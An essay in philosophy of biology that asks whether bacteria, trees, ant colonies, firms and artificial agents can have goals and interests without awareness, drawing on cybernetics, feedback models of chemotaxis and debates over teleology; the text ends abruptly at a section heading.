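# Whether a System Unaware of Any Collective Goal Can Have a Will to Thrive and Interests of Its Own

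## What the question asks

Many things behave in ways that keep them going. Bacteria swim towards food, trees grow towards light, ant colonies store seeds, and firms cut costs when sales fall. Many of these systems seem to know nothing of any goal, either their own or that of a larger group they belong to. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system can have a will to thrive, and about whether its behaviour gives it interests, so that things can go well or badly for the system itself and not only for whoever uses it. Much of the argument has taken place in the philosophy of biology and in environmental ethics, and several of its central words have more than one meaning.

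### A bacterium swimming towards food

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims by turning its flagella, the long filaments on its surface. When all of them turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When some of the motors reverse, the bundle falls apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a more or less random new direction. The cell cannot aim at anything, but its runs grow longer when conditions improve and shorter when they get worse, as Colin, Ni and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind chemicals from the water, raising or lowering the activity of an enzyme that makes the motors reverse. Slower reactions keep readjusting the receptors to the current level, which gives the cell a short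 memory, so the motors respond to changes in concentration across a wide range of levels. A cell that happens to be heading up a gradient of sugar therefore tumbles less often, and over many runs it drifts towards the source.

Anyone who watches this under a microscope will find it natural to say that the bacterium is trying to reach food. The remark could mean any of four things:

1. The bacterium behaves as if it had a goal.
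2. The bacterium is aware of the goal.
3. The goal is the bacterium's own.
4. Reaching the goal is good for the bacterium.

It is possible to accept each of these claims and deny the next. The bacterium clearly behaves as if it had a goal, since the direction of its drift depends on where the sugar is. What more it would need to actually have a goal depends on one's theory of goal-directedness. The account of flagella and receptors does not refer to awareness. The mechanism does need some trace of what the concentration was a moment ago, which chemical changes to the receptors supply, but the behaviour does not settle whether such a trace amounts to awareness of anything.

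Being aware of a goal does not make it one's own. A conscript ordered to take a hill may understand the aim and work hard at it, but the aim is still his officers', and he would go home if he could. The same doubt about whose goal it is arises for systems with no awareness. A heat-seeking missile corrects its course towards its target, but it seems more natural to attribute the aim of hitting something to the people who built and launched the missile. Nobody built or launched a bacterium, and one of the main points in dispute is whether that is enough to make its goal its own.

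A system may also have a goal of its own without being better off for reaching it. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) recounts experiments, published by the biochemist Julius Adler in 1969, that appeared to separate what attracts *E. coli* from what feeds it. The cells swam towards some chemicals that they could not metabolise, but not towards others that they metabolised extensively. Suppose that a high concentration of a chemical it cannot metabolise is a goal of the bacterium, and its own. When the cell gets there it is no better fed, and it may even be slightly worse off, since swimming uses up energy.

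One might reasonably reply that the cell's real goal is food, and that the useless chemical has misled it. But anyone who says this has identified the goal by asking what would be good for the cell, so the claim that reaching the goal is good for the cell becomes true by definition. To keep that claim substantive, one needs a way to identify the goal without appealing to the benefit.

Later research complicates the picture that Adler's results suggested. Egbert and colleagues report that other researchers did observe *E. coli* moving towards glycerol, one of the foods that had seemed not to attract it. In a different species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, attraction depends closely on metabolism. Chemicals that resemble food but provide none do not attract the cells, and when experimenters block the metabolism of one attractant, the cells stop responding to it but still respond to others. Colin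 and colleagues find that the chemicals that attract bacteria most strongly are often, but not always, the ones they prefer to consume. *Bacillus subtilis* seems to follow gradients of amino acids mainly because they lead to plant roots or decaying matter, and much less for what the amino acids themselves provide. A chemical can therefore be worth following even if it has little food value. Attracting a bacterium and nourishing it are distinct ideas because, although the same chemicals often do both, the match is loose in some cases.

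A reader also does not have to accept the four claims in order. For example, a sugar that a cell could live on may be good for the cell even if the cell is unaware of the sugar and does not pursue it.

### Consciousness, interests and moral status

"Aware" is the loosest word in the list. Philosophers call a being phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that being. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in the chapter *Moral Status* of *A Theory of Bioethics*, count a creature as sentient if it can have any such feeling, even just pain. A creature that saw colours and heard sounds but never enjoyed or minded anything would be phenomenally conscious but not sentient. Awareness of a goal differs from both because it requires some grasp of what one is pursuing. A mouse in pain is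 sentient whether or not it has any such grasp.

"Good for" is equally ambiguous. In *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, O'Neill (1992) gives the example of a gardener talking about greenfly. If she says that detergent sprays are good for greenfly, she means that they kill greenfly and so protect her roses. If she says that mild winters are good for greenfly, she means that greenfly flourish after them, which would be true even if nobody had ever grown a rose. Only the remark about mild winters implies that greenfly have a good of their own.

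Something has an interest, in the sense used here, if things can be good or bad for it, as mild winters are good for greenfly. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, uses "having interests" and "having a good of one's own" interchangeably, and points out that neither phrase, in this minimal sense, presupposes a mind. Taking an interest in something does presuppose a mind, because it means caring about that thing. People often have an interest in things they take no interest in. Bruckner (2025), in *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, gives the example of the bacteria in a person's gut. Their balance affects how well the person fares, so the person has an interest in it even without ever having thought about it. But the person has a mind and cares about other things, so the example does not show that something which never takes an interest in anything can have interests.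 Whether only things with minds can have interests is a long-standing dispute. Moosavi also notes that some writers, among them the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor, say "having interests" when they mean taking an interest, so two authors may seem to contradict each other when they agree.

A welfare subject is a being whose life or existence can go better or worse for it. Bruckner treats this as equivalent to having a good of one's own, but warns that we can call something "good for" a thing that has no such good. People say that regular oil changes are good for a car engine, and most philosophers who write about well-being take this to mean only that oil changes keep the engine fit for the work people want from it. *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (Feinberg, 1974) makes a similar contrast between a building and a pet. The custodians of the Taj Mahal preserve it for the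 sake of national pride and people who love art, and it would be strange to say that they do so for the building's welfare. But a trustee who looks after money left to a dog has the dog's interests to consider.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, to have moral status is to matter morally, at least to some degree, for one's own sake. Most people think that torturing a dog wrongs the dog, whereas slashing a painting, if it wrongs anyone, wrongs the people with a claim on it. According to DeGrazia and Millum, a being has moral status if and only if it has interests, moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations rest on its interests. On this analysis, a being could have interests but lack moral status if its interests placed nobody under any obligation. DeGrazia and Millum do not believe this ever happens, because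 they see no compelling reason to disregard any being's interests. But they also hold that only sentient beings have interests, so they do not have to decide what obligations a bacterium's interests would create.

O'Neill separates the question of what is good for a thing from the question of whether it ought to flourish. O'Neill's gardener knows what it is for greenfly to flourish and accepts that their flourishing is a good of theirs, independent of anything she wants, but she still sprays them. O'Neill sees no inconsistency in this, since one can recognise what is good for a thing, even the AIDS virus, and still believe that it ought not to flourish. The gardener may be wrong to spray the greenfly, but showing this would require a moral argument, not just more facts about what makes them flourish. By the same reasoning, concluding that bacteria have interests would not by itself give someone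 a reason to stop washing their hands.

### Two ways of being unaware of a collective goal

A collective goal is a goal of a whole made up of many agents or parts, such as a body, a colony or a firm. The phrase "unaware of any collective goal" can describe a part that knows nothing of its whole's goals, or a whole that pursues goals that neither it nor any of its members is aware of.

A neuron in a human body is an example of an unaware part. *Two lessons from ant colony organization* (World Economic Forum, 2016), which compares neurons with ants, explains that whether a neuron fires depends on the electrical stimuli it has recently received. The person it belongs to may be planning a holiday, but the neuron is unaware of that goal. The remaining question is whether the neuron has any goals or interests besides contributing to the person's. We can infer little about this from its ignorance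 of the holiday, since a bookkeeper who has never heard of the firm's plans to expand may still want a pay rise.

Ant colonies are an example of an unaware whole. In Scientific American's *The Collective Wisdom of Ants* (2016), the biologist Deborah Gordon describes how harvester ants in the deserts of the American Southwest regulate their search for seeds. Foragers lose water while they are outside, and the colony gets its water from the seeds they bring back. An ant waiting in the nest goes out only after it has met enough foragers returning with food. When seeds are plentiful, foragers return sooner, so these meetings become more frequent and more ants leave. Gordon and a colleague, Michael Greene, could change what a colony did by putting glass beads coated with the scent of ants at a particular task in the nest and varying how often the ants ran into them. Some colonies forage less on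 hot, dry days, which saves water but brings in less food. Among the roughly 300 colonies that Gordon has followed in Arizona since 1985, these tended to be the ones that had founded offspring colonies.

No ant in this account weighs water against seeds. Gordon describes the ants as acting "each without any sense of a common goal", including the queen, who only lays eggs. If saving water is a goal of the colony, then, so far as anyone can tell, nobody is aware of it. Is it a goal at all? In an earlier essay for Boston Review, Gordon writes that "The colony has no central purpose", then adds that an ant has no sense of the goals of the whole colony, which suggests that it has some. The two remarks are consistent if a system can have goals without any centre that holds them, but a sceptic would deny that it can.

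So the neuron's lack of awareness counts at most against the idea that it shares the person's goal, but in the colony's case the lack of awareness raises doubt about whether there is a goal at all, at least for those who think a goal needs someone to have it in mind. The same creature can also be both a whole and a part. A bacterium is a whole whose proteins have no awareness of where it is swimming, and it becomes a part when it settles with others in a biofilm (a dense layer of cells on a surface).

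### The test cases

Nine cases, ranging from very simple to very complex, raise most of the difficulties. The simplest is a marble in a bowl. If it is pushed up any side, it rolls back to the bottom, and gravity and friction fully explain why. A thermostat also brings a room back to a certain temperature, but it detects the difference and switches the heating on or off, and somebody else chose the temperature. A candle flame has no target set by a designer and no detector, but its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, so it keeps itself alight for as long as wax and air last. Some arguments derive a living thing's interests from the way it is organised. According to Moosavi, some critics object that flames and hurricanes also maintain themselves, yet few people would say that they have interests.

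The bacterium also maintains itself, and it moves in response to its surroundings. A tree stays in place, but its growth responds to many conditions. Bruckner describes trees at the edge of a wood bending over a meadow towards the light, beans growing thicker stems in windy places, and the Venus flytrap, which closes only if something touches two of its triggers within 20 seconds. A cancer cell raises a different problem, because any good of its own would conflict with the good of the whole it belongs to. It descends from the body's own cells and multiplies at the body's expense, and if it multiplies enough, it destroys the body it depends on.

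The last three cases are the ant colony, the firm and the artificial agent. Unlike a colony, a firm has members with minds, and some of them usually know what the firm is trying to do. But what is good for the firm may not be good for them. O'Neill mentions the workers' cooperative, whose members may have to sacrifice their own interests to keep it competitive. An artificial agent is a machine or program that pursues goals flexibly. It raises the same doubt as the thermostat, because people gave it those goals. Bruckner imagines a self-driving car that has no feelings but recharges itself, changes its own brake fluid and drives to a garage when it needs a part. He thinks that even if all humans died and the cars carried on, driving off a cliff would still be bad for such a car, though he concedes that this will not persuade readers with strong contrary intuitions.

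## Goal-directed behaviour

Explaining a bacterium's swimming by the food it is trying to reach raises an old puzzle. Causes come before their effects, but the cell has not reached the food yet and may never do so. Human behaviour is easier to explain, because a present thought of dinner can send someone to the kitchen. Bacteria presumably have no such thoughts, so in the mid-twentieth century biologists, engineers and philosophers tried to define goal-directedness without mentioning minds. If one of these definitions works, a bacterium really does have goals, and one might hope to derive its interests from them.

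Biologists also wanted a word for the purposiveness of living things that did not suggest that evolution itself follows a plan. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, traces that word, "teleonomy", to Colin Pittendrigh in 1958. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr later defined it more precisely. On Mayr's account, an evolved program guides a teleonomic process to an endpoint that stops it, as when a salmon returns to the stream where it hatched. The program, which Mayr thought of mainly as instructions in DNA, exists before the salmon sets out, so no future event has to cause the journey. Okasha considers the program at best a metaphor, because what genes do depends heavily on the conditions around them. A rival account from engineering does not mention genes.

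### Steering by error

During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) set out the idea by classifying behaviour by what an outside observer can detect. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy, and passive if all the energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event.

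"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that an observer can interpret as directed at a goal. It acknowledges that "can interpret" is vague and uses feedback to make the idea more precise. Behaviour is teleological when it is controlled by the error, which is the difference between the object's present state and the final one. The feedback is negative because signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it. A target-seeking torpedo behaves teleologically, but a clock does not, because its movement does not tend towards any final condition, even though people design clocks for a purpose. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, since it is over too quickly for signals from the frog to correct it.

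"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes a patient with damage to the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. When he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely from side to side until the water spills. A machine with badly damped feedback misses a moving target in the same way. The patient presumably knows what he is trying to do, but he fails to correct his movement. An amoeba following a moving source does correct its movement, though there is no evidence that it anticipates where the source will go. Awareness of a goal therefore seems to be different from control by error, and a definition of goal-directed behaviour based on error can apply to systems that are aware of nothing.

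Even so, Rosenblueth and colleagues trace the concept of purpose to our awareness of voluntary activity. Someone who decides to pick up a glass, for example, selects the result, and the muscles follow. This need not conflict with finding purposes in things that lack awareness. People may learn what a purpose is from their own case and then discover purposes elsewhere, just as they learn what heat is by feeling it and then measure it in stars. A more serious difficulty is that the error is the distance from a final state "interpreted as the purpose", and the definition does not settle which interpretation is correct.

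### Attractors and basins

The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for the signs of a goal in a system's behaviour as a whole. He called behaviour plastic if the system can reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to disturbances that could keep it from that end. His standard example, simplified in Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, is the regulation of water in the blood of mammals. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change, so the blood stays close to 90% water. Nagel wanted a definition that would cover people, organisms without intentions and inanimate systems.

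Heylighen's *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* restates these signs in terms of dynamical systems. Each state that a system could be in is a point in a space. For a marble in a bowl, a point gives its position and velocity. For a cell, it might give the concentrations of thousands of chemicals. As the system changes, it traces a path through this space. An attractor is a region that the system can enter but not leave, unless something disturbs it. The attractor's basin is the set of states from which the system ends up there. The marble's attractor is a single point, at rest at the bottom of the bowl, and its basin is every combination of position and velocity from which the marble will not escape over the rim.

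Plasticity then means that many paths lead from the basin to the attractor, and persistence means that the system still reaches the attractor after a disturbance that leaves it inside the basin. Each state leads to the next by ordinary causes, so no future state has to pull the system towards it.

On this description a marble looks as goal-directed as an animal. Heylighen avoids this result by requiring a goal to be a far-from-equilibrium attractor, one that the system can stay in only with a continuing supply of energy. A marble can lie at the bottom of a bowl forever without such a supply, whereas *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) describes death as the only true equilibrium of a living organism. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, which Heylighen wrote with Cliff Joslyn, a stable system returns to its equilibrium without effort, but a goal-directed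 one has to intervene, doing work to maintain a state that would not otherwise last. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (2021) contrasts a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows, with a sailing boat, which can zigzag into the wind while drawing its power from it.

Energy alone does not seem to make a system goal-directed, however. A pan of liquid heated from below may form circulating currents, called convection cells, which last only as long as the heat does. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, an account of the Brussels project to which Heylighen's work belongs, denies that these are goal-directed, because a small drop in the temperature difference can destroy them. A goal-directed system must also be resilient, able to recover from a wide range of disturbances, but according to the same account it needs neither consciousness nor a nervous system.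 Resilience is a matter of degree, since a candle flame recovers from a light draught but goes out in a strong one. CLEA concedes that nobody yet knows how large a basin of attraction must be for a system to count as goal-directed.

Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, object that the energy requirement excludes too much. They work with Lenia, a computer simulation in which every cell of a grid follows the same rule and some patterns keep their shape as they travel. They placed four such patterns in ten environments containing regions from which no information could reach them, and started each pattern in 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from these regions or move along their edges, while the fourth usually died on meeting one. The rule does not specify avoidance. The attractor fixes a pattern's shape but not its heading, so a disturbance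 on one side can distort the pattern and leave it facing another way once it recovers.

Lenia has no quantity that acts as energy, so Heylighen's condition rules out its patterns however flexible their behaviour is. Cool and colleagues suggest dropping the condition and grading systems by the structure of their attractors, which would put a ball in a bowl on the same scale as Lenia's patterns and human beings. This is consistent, but it gives up the distinction Heylighen's condition was meant to preserve.

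### Chemotaxis in numbers

Bacterial chemotaxis, the swimming behaviour described earlier, shows how a system can correct for a disturbance in a way that a marble cannot. Let *a* be the activity of the enzyme that makes the flagellar motors reverse. Let *u* be the stimulus, here the amount of attractant around the cell. Let *m* be the methylation level of the receptors, that is, how many small chemical groups they carry. Two enzymes, which Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, name as CheR and CheB, add and remove these groups. A simple model of the system has two equations:

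a = m − u

dm/dt = k(a\* − a)

In the first equation, attractant lowers the activity and methylation raises it. In the second, methylation rises while the activity is below a certain level, a\*, and falls while it is above. The constant *k* determines how fast this happens. *Maxwell's demon in biochemical signal transduction with feedback loop* uses a linear model of the same general form, with random noise added.

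Suppose that the activity has settled at a\* and the stimulus suddenly jumps by an amount *D*. Methylation takes time to change, so the activity at once falls by *D*, and the error, a − a\*, is −D. The stimulus then stays constant, which means that the error changes only as methylation does, at a rate of −k times its own size. The error after *t* seconds is therefore −D·exp(−kt). With k = 0.1 per second and D = 0.5, it shrinks as follows:

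| Time after the jump | Error in activity | Rise in methylation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | −0.500 | 0 |
| 10 seconds | −0.184 | 0.316 |
| 30 seconds | −0.025 | 0.475 |

Eventually methylation rises by 0.5, which cancels the jump in the stimulus, and the activity returns to a\* although the extra attractant is still there. Engineers call this integral feedback because the correction is a running total, or integral, of past errors, which keeps growing until the error is gone. Changing *k* would affect how long the return takes but not the final activity. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) use this structure in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* to explain earlier evidence that the cell's adaptation stays precise even when the amounts and reaction rates of its components change dramatically.

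In real cells, according to *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races*, adaptation takes a few seconds after a small stimulus and around ten minutes after a large dose of the amino acid aspartate. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, found that adaptation becomes less exact as attractant concentrations rise.

By contrast, a marble in a bowl moves up the side and settles there under a constant sideways force, such as a steady breeze. If the bowl is part of a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres and the force is a tenth of the marble's weight, the marble comes to rest about 1 centimetre from the bottom. It cannot settle at the bottom while the force lasts, because the bowl pushes it back only when it is off centre. The marble has no counterpart to methylation, which can hold a correction in place after the error has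 disappeared.

Integral feedback is a real difference between the two systems, but it is less clear that it shows what the bacterium's goal is. The loop restores a level of enzyme activity inside the cell, which the cell could have with or without food. If the cell swims up a gradient so that the stimulus rises at a steady rate *r*, the error settles at −r/k instead of disappearing. With r = 0.01 per second and k still 0.1, the activity stays 0.1 below a\*, which lengthens the cell's runs. The cell drifts towards food because the loop lags. If the loop corrected every error instantly, the cell would tumble at the same rate whichever way it swam.

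If the goal is whatever state the feedback restores, the goal in this model is constant enzyme activity, which is hardly ever what people mean when they say that a bacterium is looking for food. One can also describe the marble's behaviour in more than one way. In a breeze, it fails to return to the bottom of the bowl, but it does reach the point of lowest energy available to it, and one could call that its goal. Okasha complains more generally that behaviour leaves "the" goal heavily underdetermined. He discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that rise and sink each day. They respond mainly to light, but they probably benefit from something that varies with it, such as safety from predators. Their movements are the same whether one calls the goal constant light or safety.

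### Pendulums and the equilibrium problem

Bedau thinks that definitions of this kind fail for a deeper reason. Marbles in bowls and pendulums in gusty air reach their resting states from many starting points and return to them after a push, so they pass Nagel's tests, but hardly anyone believes that they have goals. Bedau calls the task of excluding such systems the equilibrium problem. He concentrates on behavioural definitions, but he holds that definitions based on internal feedback loops have the same problem.

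Nagel's own remedy was to require the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment does not fix the value of another. This can exclude an ideal pendulum, but not one whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature, or one that hangs from a balloon that rises and falls with the air pressure. Both meet the requirement because gravity determines neither the temperature nor the air pressure, yet neither pendulum seems any more goal-directed than an ordinary one.

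Requiring at least two independent restoring forces would exclude these pendulums, since only gravity restores them to rest. But it would not exclude Bedau's example of a steel bob hanging above a magnet. Gravity and magnetism both restore this magnetic pendulum to rest, and it still has no goal. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys and muscles respond to the concentration and not to each other. Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones would also exclude too much, because the two are in balance in any goal-directed system that works properly.

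Nagel later proposed that the system itself must bring this balance about. He had in mind the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing its steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor, the laws of nature no longer tie the spread of the arms to the speed of the engine. But the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl also depends on structure, since it would no longer happen if the bowl were smashed.

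Bedau finally argues against the suggestion that, in goal-directed behaviour, the causal connection between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. He imagines a pendulum with a rubber band and a steel bob in a gravity-free chamber, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. Traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature, which changes the length of the band. Adding more parts like these, however many, would not give the pendulum a goal. Bedau does not discuss Heylighen's account, but the example is also relevant to it because this pendulum needs a continuing supply of energy to return to rest.

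Some would rather accept that marbles have goals. Nagel himself saw the problem with this, which is that the word "goal" would then apply to nearly every process and so distinguish nothing. Others might say that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it tends towards. Bedau replies that there are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and that caring whether a marble comes back does not give it a goal. Okasha takes more seriously the related view that we project goal-directedness onto systems. On this view, a tadpole's development and a firefly's mating display belong together only because both strike us as like the conscious pursuit of an aim. This does not require anyone to care about the outcome, so it avoids part of Bedau's reply. But it would mean that a bacterium's goals depend too much on human psychology to tell us much about the bacterium's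 own interests.

### Benefit as the missing ingredient

Bedau argues that a marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom of a bowl need not be good for anyone or anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine. To test this explanation, he imagines a creature whose organ of balance resembles a marble in a bowl. The creature keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. The marble moves exactly as it did before, but the organ has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. The same is true if people use a marble in a bowl to measure how stable a surface is.

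A natural objection is that the creature has a goal because it is much more complicated than a marble. Bedau replies that a solar system with many planets, rings and moons can contain a simple equilibrium system without anything in it having a goal. This shows that complexity in general is not enough, but it leaves open whether some particular kind of organisation is, and an animal is organised very differently from a solar system. Bedau says he has a general argument against every condition of this sort, but he gives it elsewhere.

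Bedau does not claim that benefit is sufficient for goal-directedness, and it clearly isn't. A pond that returns to its usual level after rain may be good for the frogs in it without having any goal. On his account, a goal-directed system doesn't have to deliver a benefit either, since it may be enough that a suitable person believed or intended that it would. This allows for a useless machine that its inventor thought would help people, but it does not obviously help with *E. coli* swimming towards a chemical it cannot metabolise, because no inventor had any beliefs about that. Bedau could say that the cell's general tendency to follow attractants benefits it, even when a particular journey does not. He would then have to explain why the benefits of the tendency give a goal to journeys that bring no benefit.

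Benefit in Bedau's sense does not require awareness. Water is good for a plant, much as mild winters are good for O'Neill's greenfly, even though the plant takes no interest in it. Bedau contrasts the plant with the whirlpool in a draining bath, which also needs a constant flow of water but has no interests for the water to serve. He does not explain why plants have interests and whirlpools do not, and says that an explanation would require a theory of value.

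Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, also argue that a purely behavioural description leaves out the fact that goal-directed activity can go right or wrong. Their main example is blood clotting. A short sequence of amino acids in the protein collagen, which an injury normally exposes, activates platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot. Because the sequence is only a marker of injury, mistakes are possible, such as a clot that forms when it should not and blocks an artery. Mistakes in this sense do not presuppose consciousness. But Hill and colleagues explain success and error by how well or badly a living thing does in its environment, so their standard already refers to something very close to benefit.

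### Whether integral feedback answers Bedau

None of Bedau's named pendulums has a part that adds up past errors. In a steady breeze, the rubber and magnetic pendulums would hang at an angle until the breeze stopped, just as the marble would rest off centre. A defender of the engineering approach could therefore require a goal-directed system to cancel the effect of a constant disturbance completely. According to *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010), a principle of control theory implies that any system able to do this can be redescribed as one with integral feedback. This requirement excludes marbles but admits the model bacterium, and it picks out a specific structure, which a demand for more complexity would not do.

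But the requirement also excludes some standard examples of goal-directed systems. When the load on an engine increases, a simple Watt governor lets the engine settle at a slightly lower speed, because the steam valve stays further open only while the governor's arms hang lower. The governor therefore corrects most of the error but never all of it. Real *E. coli* at high concentrations of attractant would also fail a strict requirement. The requirement could instead allow a small remaining error, but a marble in a steep enough bowl can also meet that standard.

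The requirement may also be too permissive. On a lifeless planet, volcanoes might release carbon dioxide at a steady rate while rock weathering removes it at a rate that depends only on temperature. If the planet's sun becomes permanently brighter, the surface warms, weathering speeds up, and carbon dioxide falls until removal again equals supply, which happens at exactly the old temperature. The stock of carbon dioxide corresponds to methylation, and the planet has integral feedback. Nothing lives there that could be better or worse off. Bedau would surely deny that the planet has the goal of staying at that temperature, and most people would probably agree with him.

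A defender of this definition could accept that the planet has a goal. The definition would still exclude marbles and most pendulums, so Nagel's worry that nearly everything would have a goal no longer holds. It seems a reasonable definition for an engineer. But goals defined this way don't show what is good for a system, because the planet doesn't benefit from keeping its temperature constant.

### Why interests cannot simply follow from goals

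The hope of deriving interests from goals rests on an argument such as this:

1. The bacterium has the goal of reaching food.
2. If a thing has a goal, reaching it is good for that thing.
3. So reaching food is good for the bacterium.

On Bedau's view, the second premise is false as it stands, since a governor's goal may be good only for the people who use the engine. The premise could be restricted to things that pursue goals for their own benefit, but then the first premise must be that the bacterium is one of them. No designer intended the bacterium's swimming to be useful, and no user need gain from it, but to show that it swims for its own benefit, one would first have to show that food is good for it, which is the argument's conclusion. The argument is valid, but it cannot persuade anyone who doubts that bacteria have interests.

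Bedau considers a related worry, that his theory is circular. It explains goals by what is good for a thing, while many philosophers have explained what is good for a thing by its natural function or end. He answers that one can combine his theory with a different account of value. He adds that even if goals and goods depend on each other, a theory that links them may still be informative, as theories of other interdependent concepts are. This is a fair defence of the two definitions, but it does not support the argument about the bacterium, because someone who doubts both that the bacterium has a good of its own and that it has a goal of its own can reject the two claims together.

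Giving up Bedau's view removes the circularity but leaves the second premise without support. If a goal is only a state that a system restores after a disturbance, it is easy to show that a bacterium has goals, but the lifeless planet has one too, and reaching it is not good for the planet. A defender of the bacterium's interests therefore needs a reason to think that food is good for it that does not already assume it has interests or apply equally to the planet. One candidate is that a bacterium, unlike a planet or a pendulum, produces its own parts.

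## Awareness of a goal

A planet that drifts back to its old temperature does not produce its own parts, and nothing on it has any idea what temperature it is returning to. A gardener who keeps a greenhouse at 20 degrees has such an idea, and many people would say that this makes the goal hers. But having an idea of a goal can mean several things, and a system may have such an idea in some of these senses but not others.

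### Six grades

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| No stored goal | A cup of tea cools to the temperature of the room. |
| Stored set point | A thermostat compares the room with the setting on its dial. |
| Represented outcome | A rat presses a lever for food, and presses less once that food has come to disgust it. |
| Reportable goal | A commuter can say that she is walking to the station, and works out another way when a road is closed. |
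| Felt want | A thirsty walker longs for water. |
| Reflective knowledge | A student realises that she is studying medicine to please her father, and wonders whether to go on. |

The commuter is clearly aware of a goal, in the sense of having a conscious or reportable grasp of it. Whether the rat has any such awareness is a separate question.

A cup of tea cools to room temperature, but nothing in the cup represents that temperature before the tea reaches it. A thermostat does store its target temperature, and turning the dial changes the temperature the room settles at even if everything else stays the same. The model bacterium described earlier is harder to classify. Its enzyme activity returns to a fixed level, but that level may just be the point where the effects of two other enzymes balance, in which case the cell has no separate record of it.

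A simple thermostat has a set point but does not represent warmth as the result of anything it does. If the boiler breaks down, the thermostat keeps signaling for heat all night. A system that represented warmth as the result of its switching could stop or try something else when switching no longer produced warmth.

An outcome can also guide a person's action without her being able to report it. When she reaches for a cup, the parts of her brain that control the movement probably represent where her fingers should end up, but she could not say what angle her wrist will be at. She can report other goals that she has no feelings about. For example, she may plan to renew her passport in March, fit other plans around it and do it on time, without longing for a passport.

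Felt wants can occur without reflection. A thirsty toddler wants water without thinking about wanting it. Felt wants may not even need a represented outcome, since a hungry newborn seems to feel bad without having in mind what would help. A person can also know on reflection that she has a goal without feeling a desire for it. The medical student might work out from her choices that she is after her father's approval, yet feel no desire for it when she looks for one. The table therefore gives only a rough order, and feeling in particular can be present or absent independently of the rest.

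### Three uses of "goal" in biology

Biologists do not all mean the same thing when they attribute a goal to an animal. Okasha distinguishes three contexts. In the debate between Mayr and Nagel, a goal was an endpoint that a process reliably reaches, so an insect flying towards a light had one. In cognitive ethology, which studies animal minds through behaviour, "goal-directed" means that the behaviour results from a mental representation of the goal. Researchers in that field use the same insect as an example of merely instinctive behaviour. Evolutionary biologists often treat an organism as if it were an agent trying to survive and reproduce. They may say, for example, that female rats kill malformed offspring because the mothers know the young will die and do not want to waste resources on them.

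The evolutionary explanation can be correct even if the animal neither knows about the goal nor wants it, because "goal" here means the function of the behaviour. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, as if they wanted the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple, and its behaviour too rigid, for it to really want this.

He still defends this way of speaking as not empty, because it assumes that an organism's traits all serve one overall end, and that assumption can be false. For example, a liver fluke can make an ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp onto the tip, where a sheep may swallow it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep, but the ant gains nothing. A biologist who asked what the ant was trying to achieve by climbing would misunderstand the behaviour.

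Okasha is more sceptical about endpoints. He doubts that a developing tadpole and a migrating salmon share anything important unless both contain some inner state that represents where they are going. For the salmon, an explanation based on representation has an advantage over one based on feedback, because the fish could still represent its home stream even if the stream had dried up and no signal from it could correct the fish's course. Such a representation need not be conscious. The tadpole is a harder case, because its genes would have to represent the adult frog, and it is controversial whether genes represent anything of the sort.

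Okasha accepts that some animals act on representations of their goals. If much human behaviour works this way, he argues, evolutionary continuity and the similarity of nervous systems make it likely that some animal behaviour does too. But clever behaviour alone is weak evidence of such representations. *Portia* spiders hunt by making detours around obstacles, even when this means losing sight of their prey, and they seem to scan the ground before setting out. Okasha reports that they do not plan the route. Experiments showed that they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of vision, which determines which way they move at each moment. Testing whether an outcome guides an animal requires changing the outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

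### Spoiling the reward

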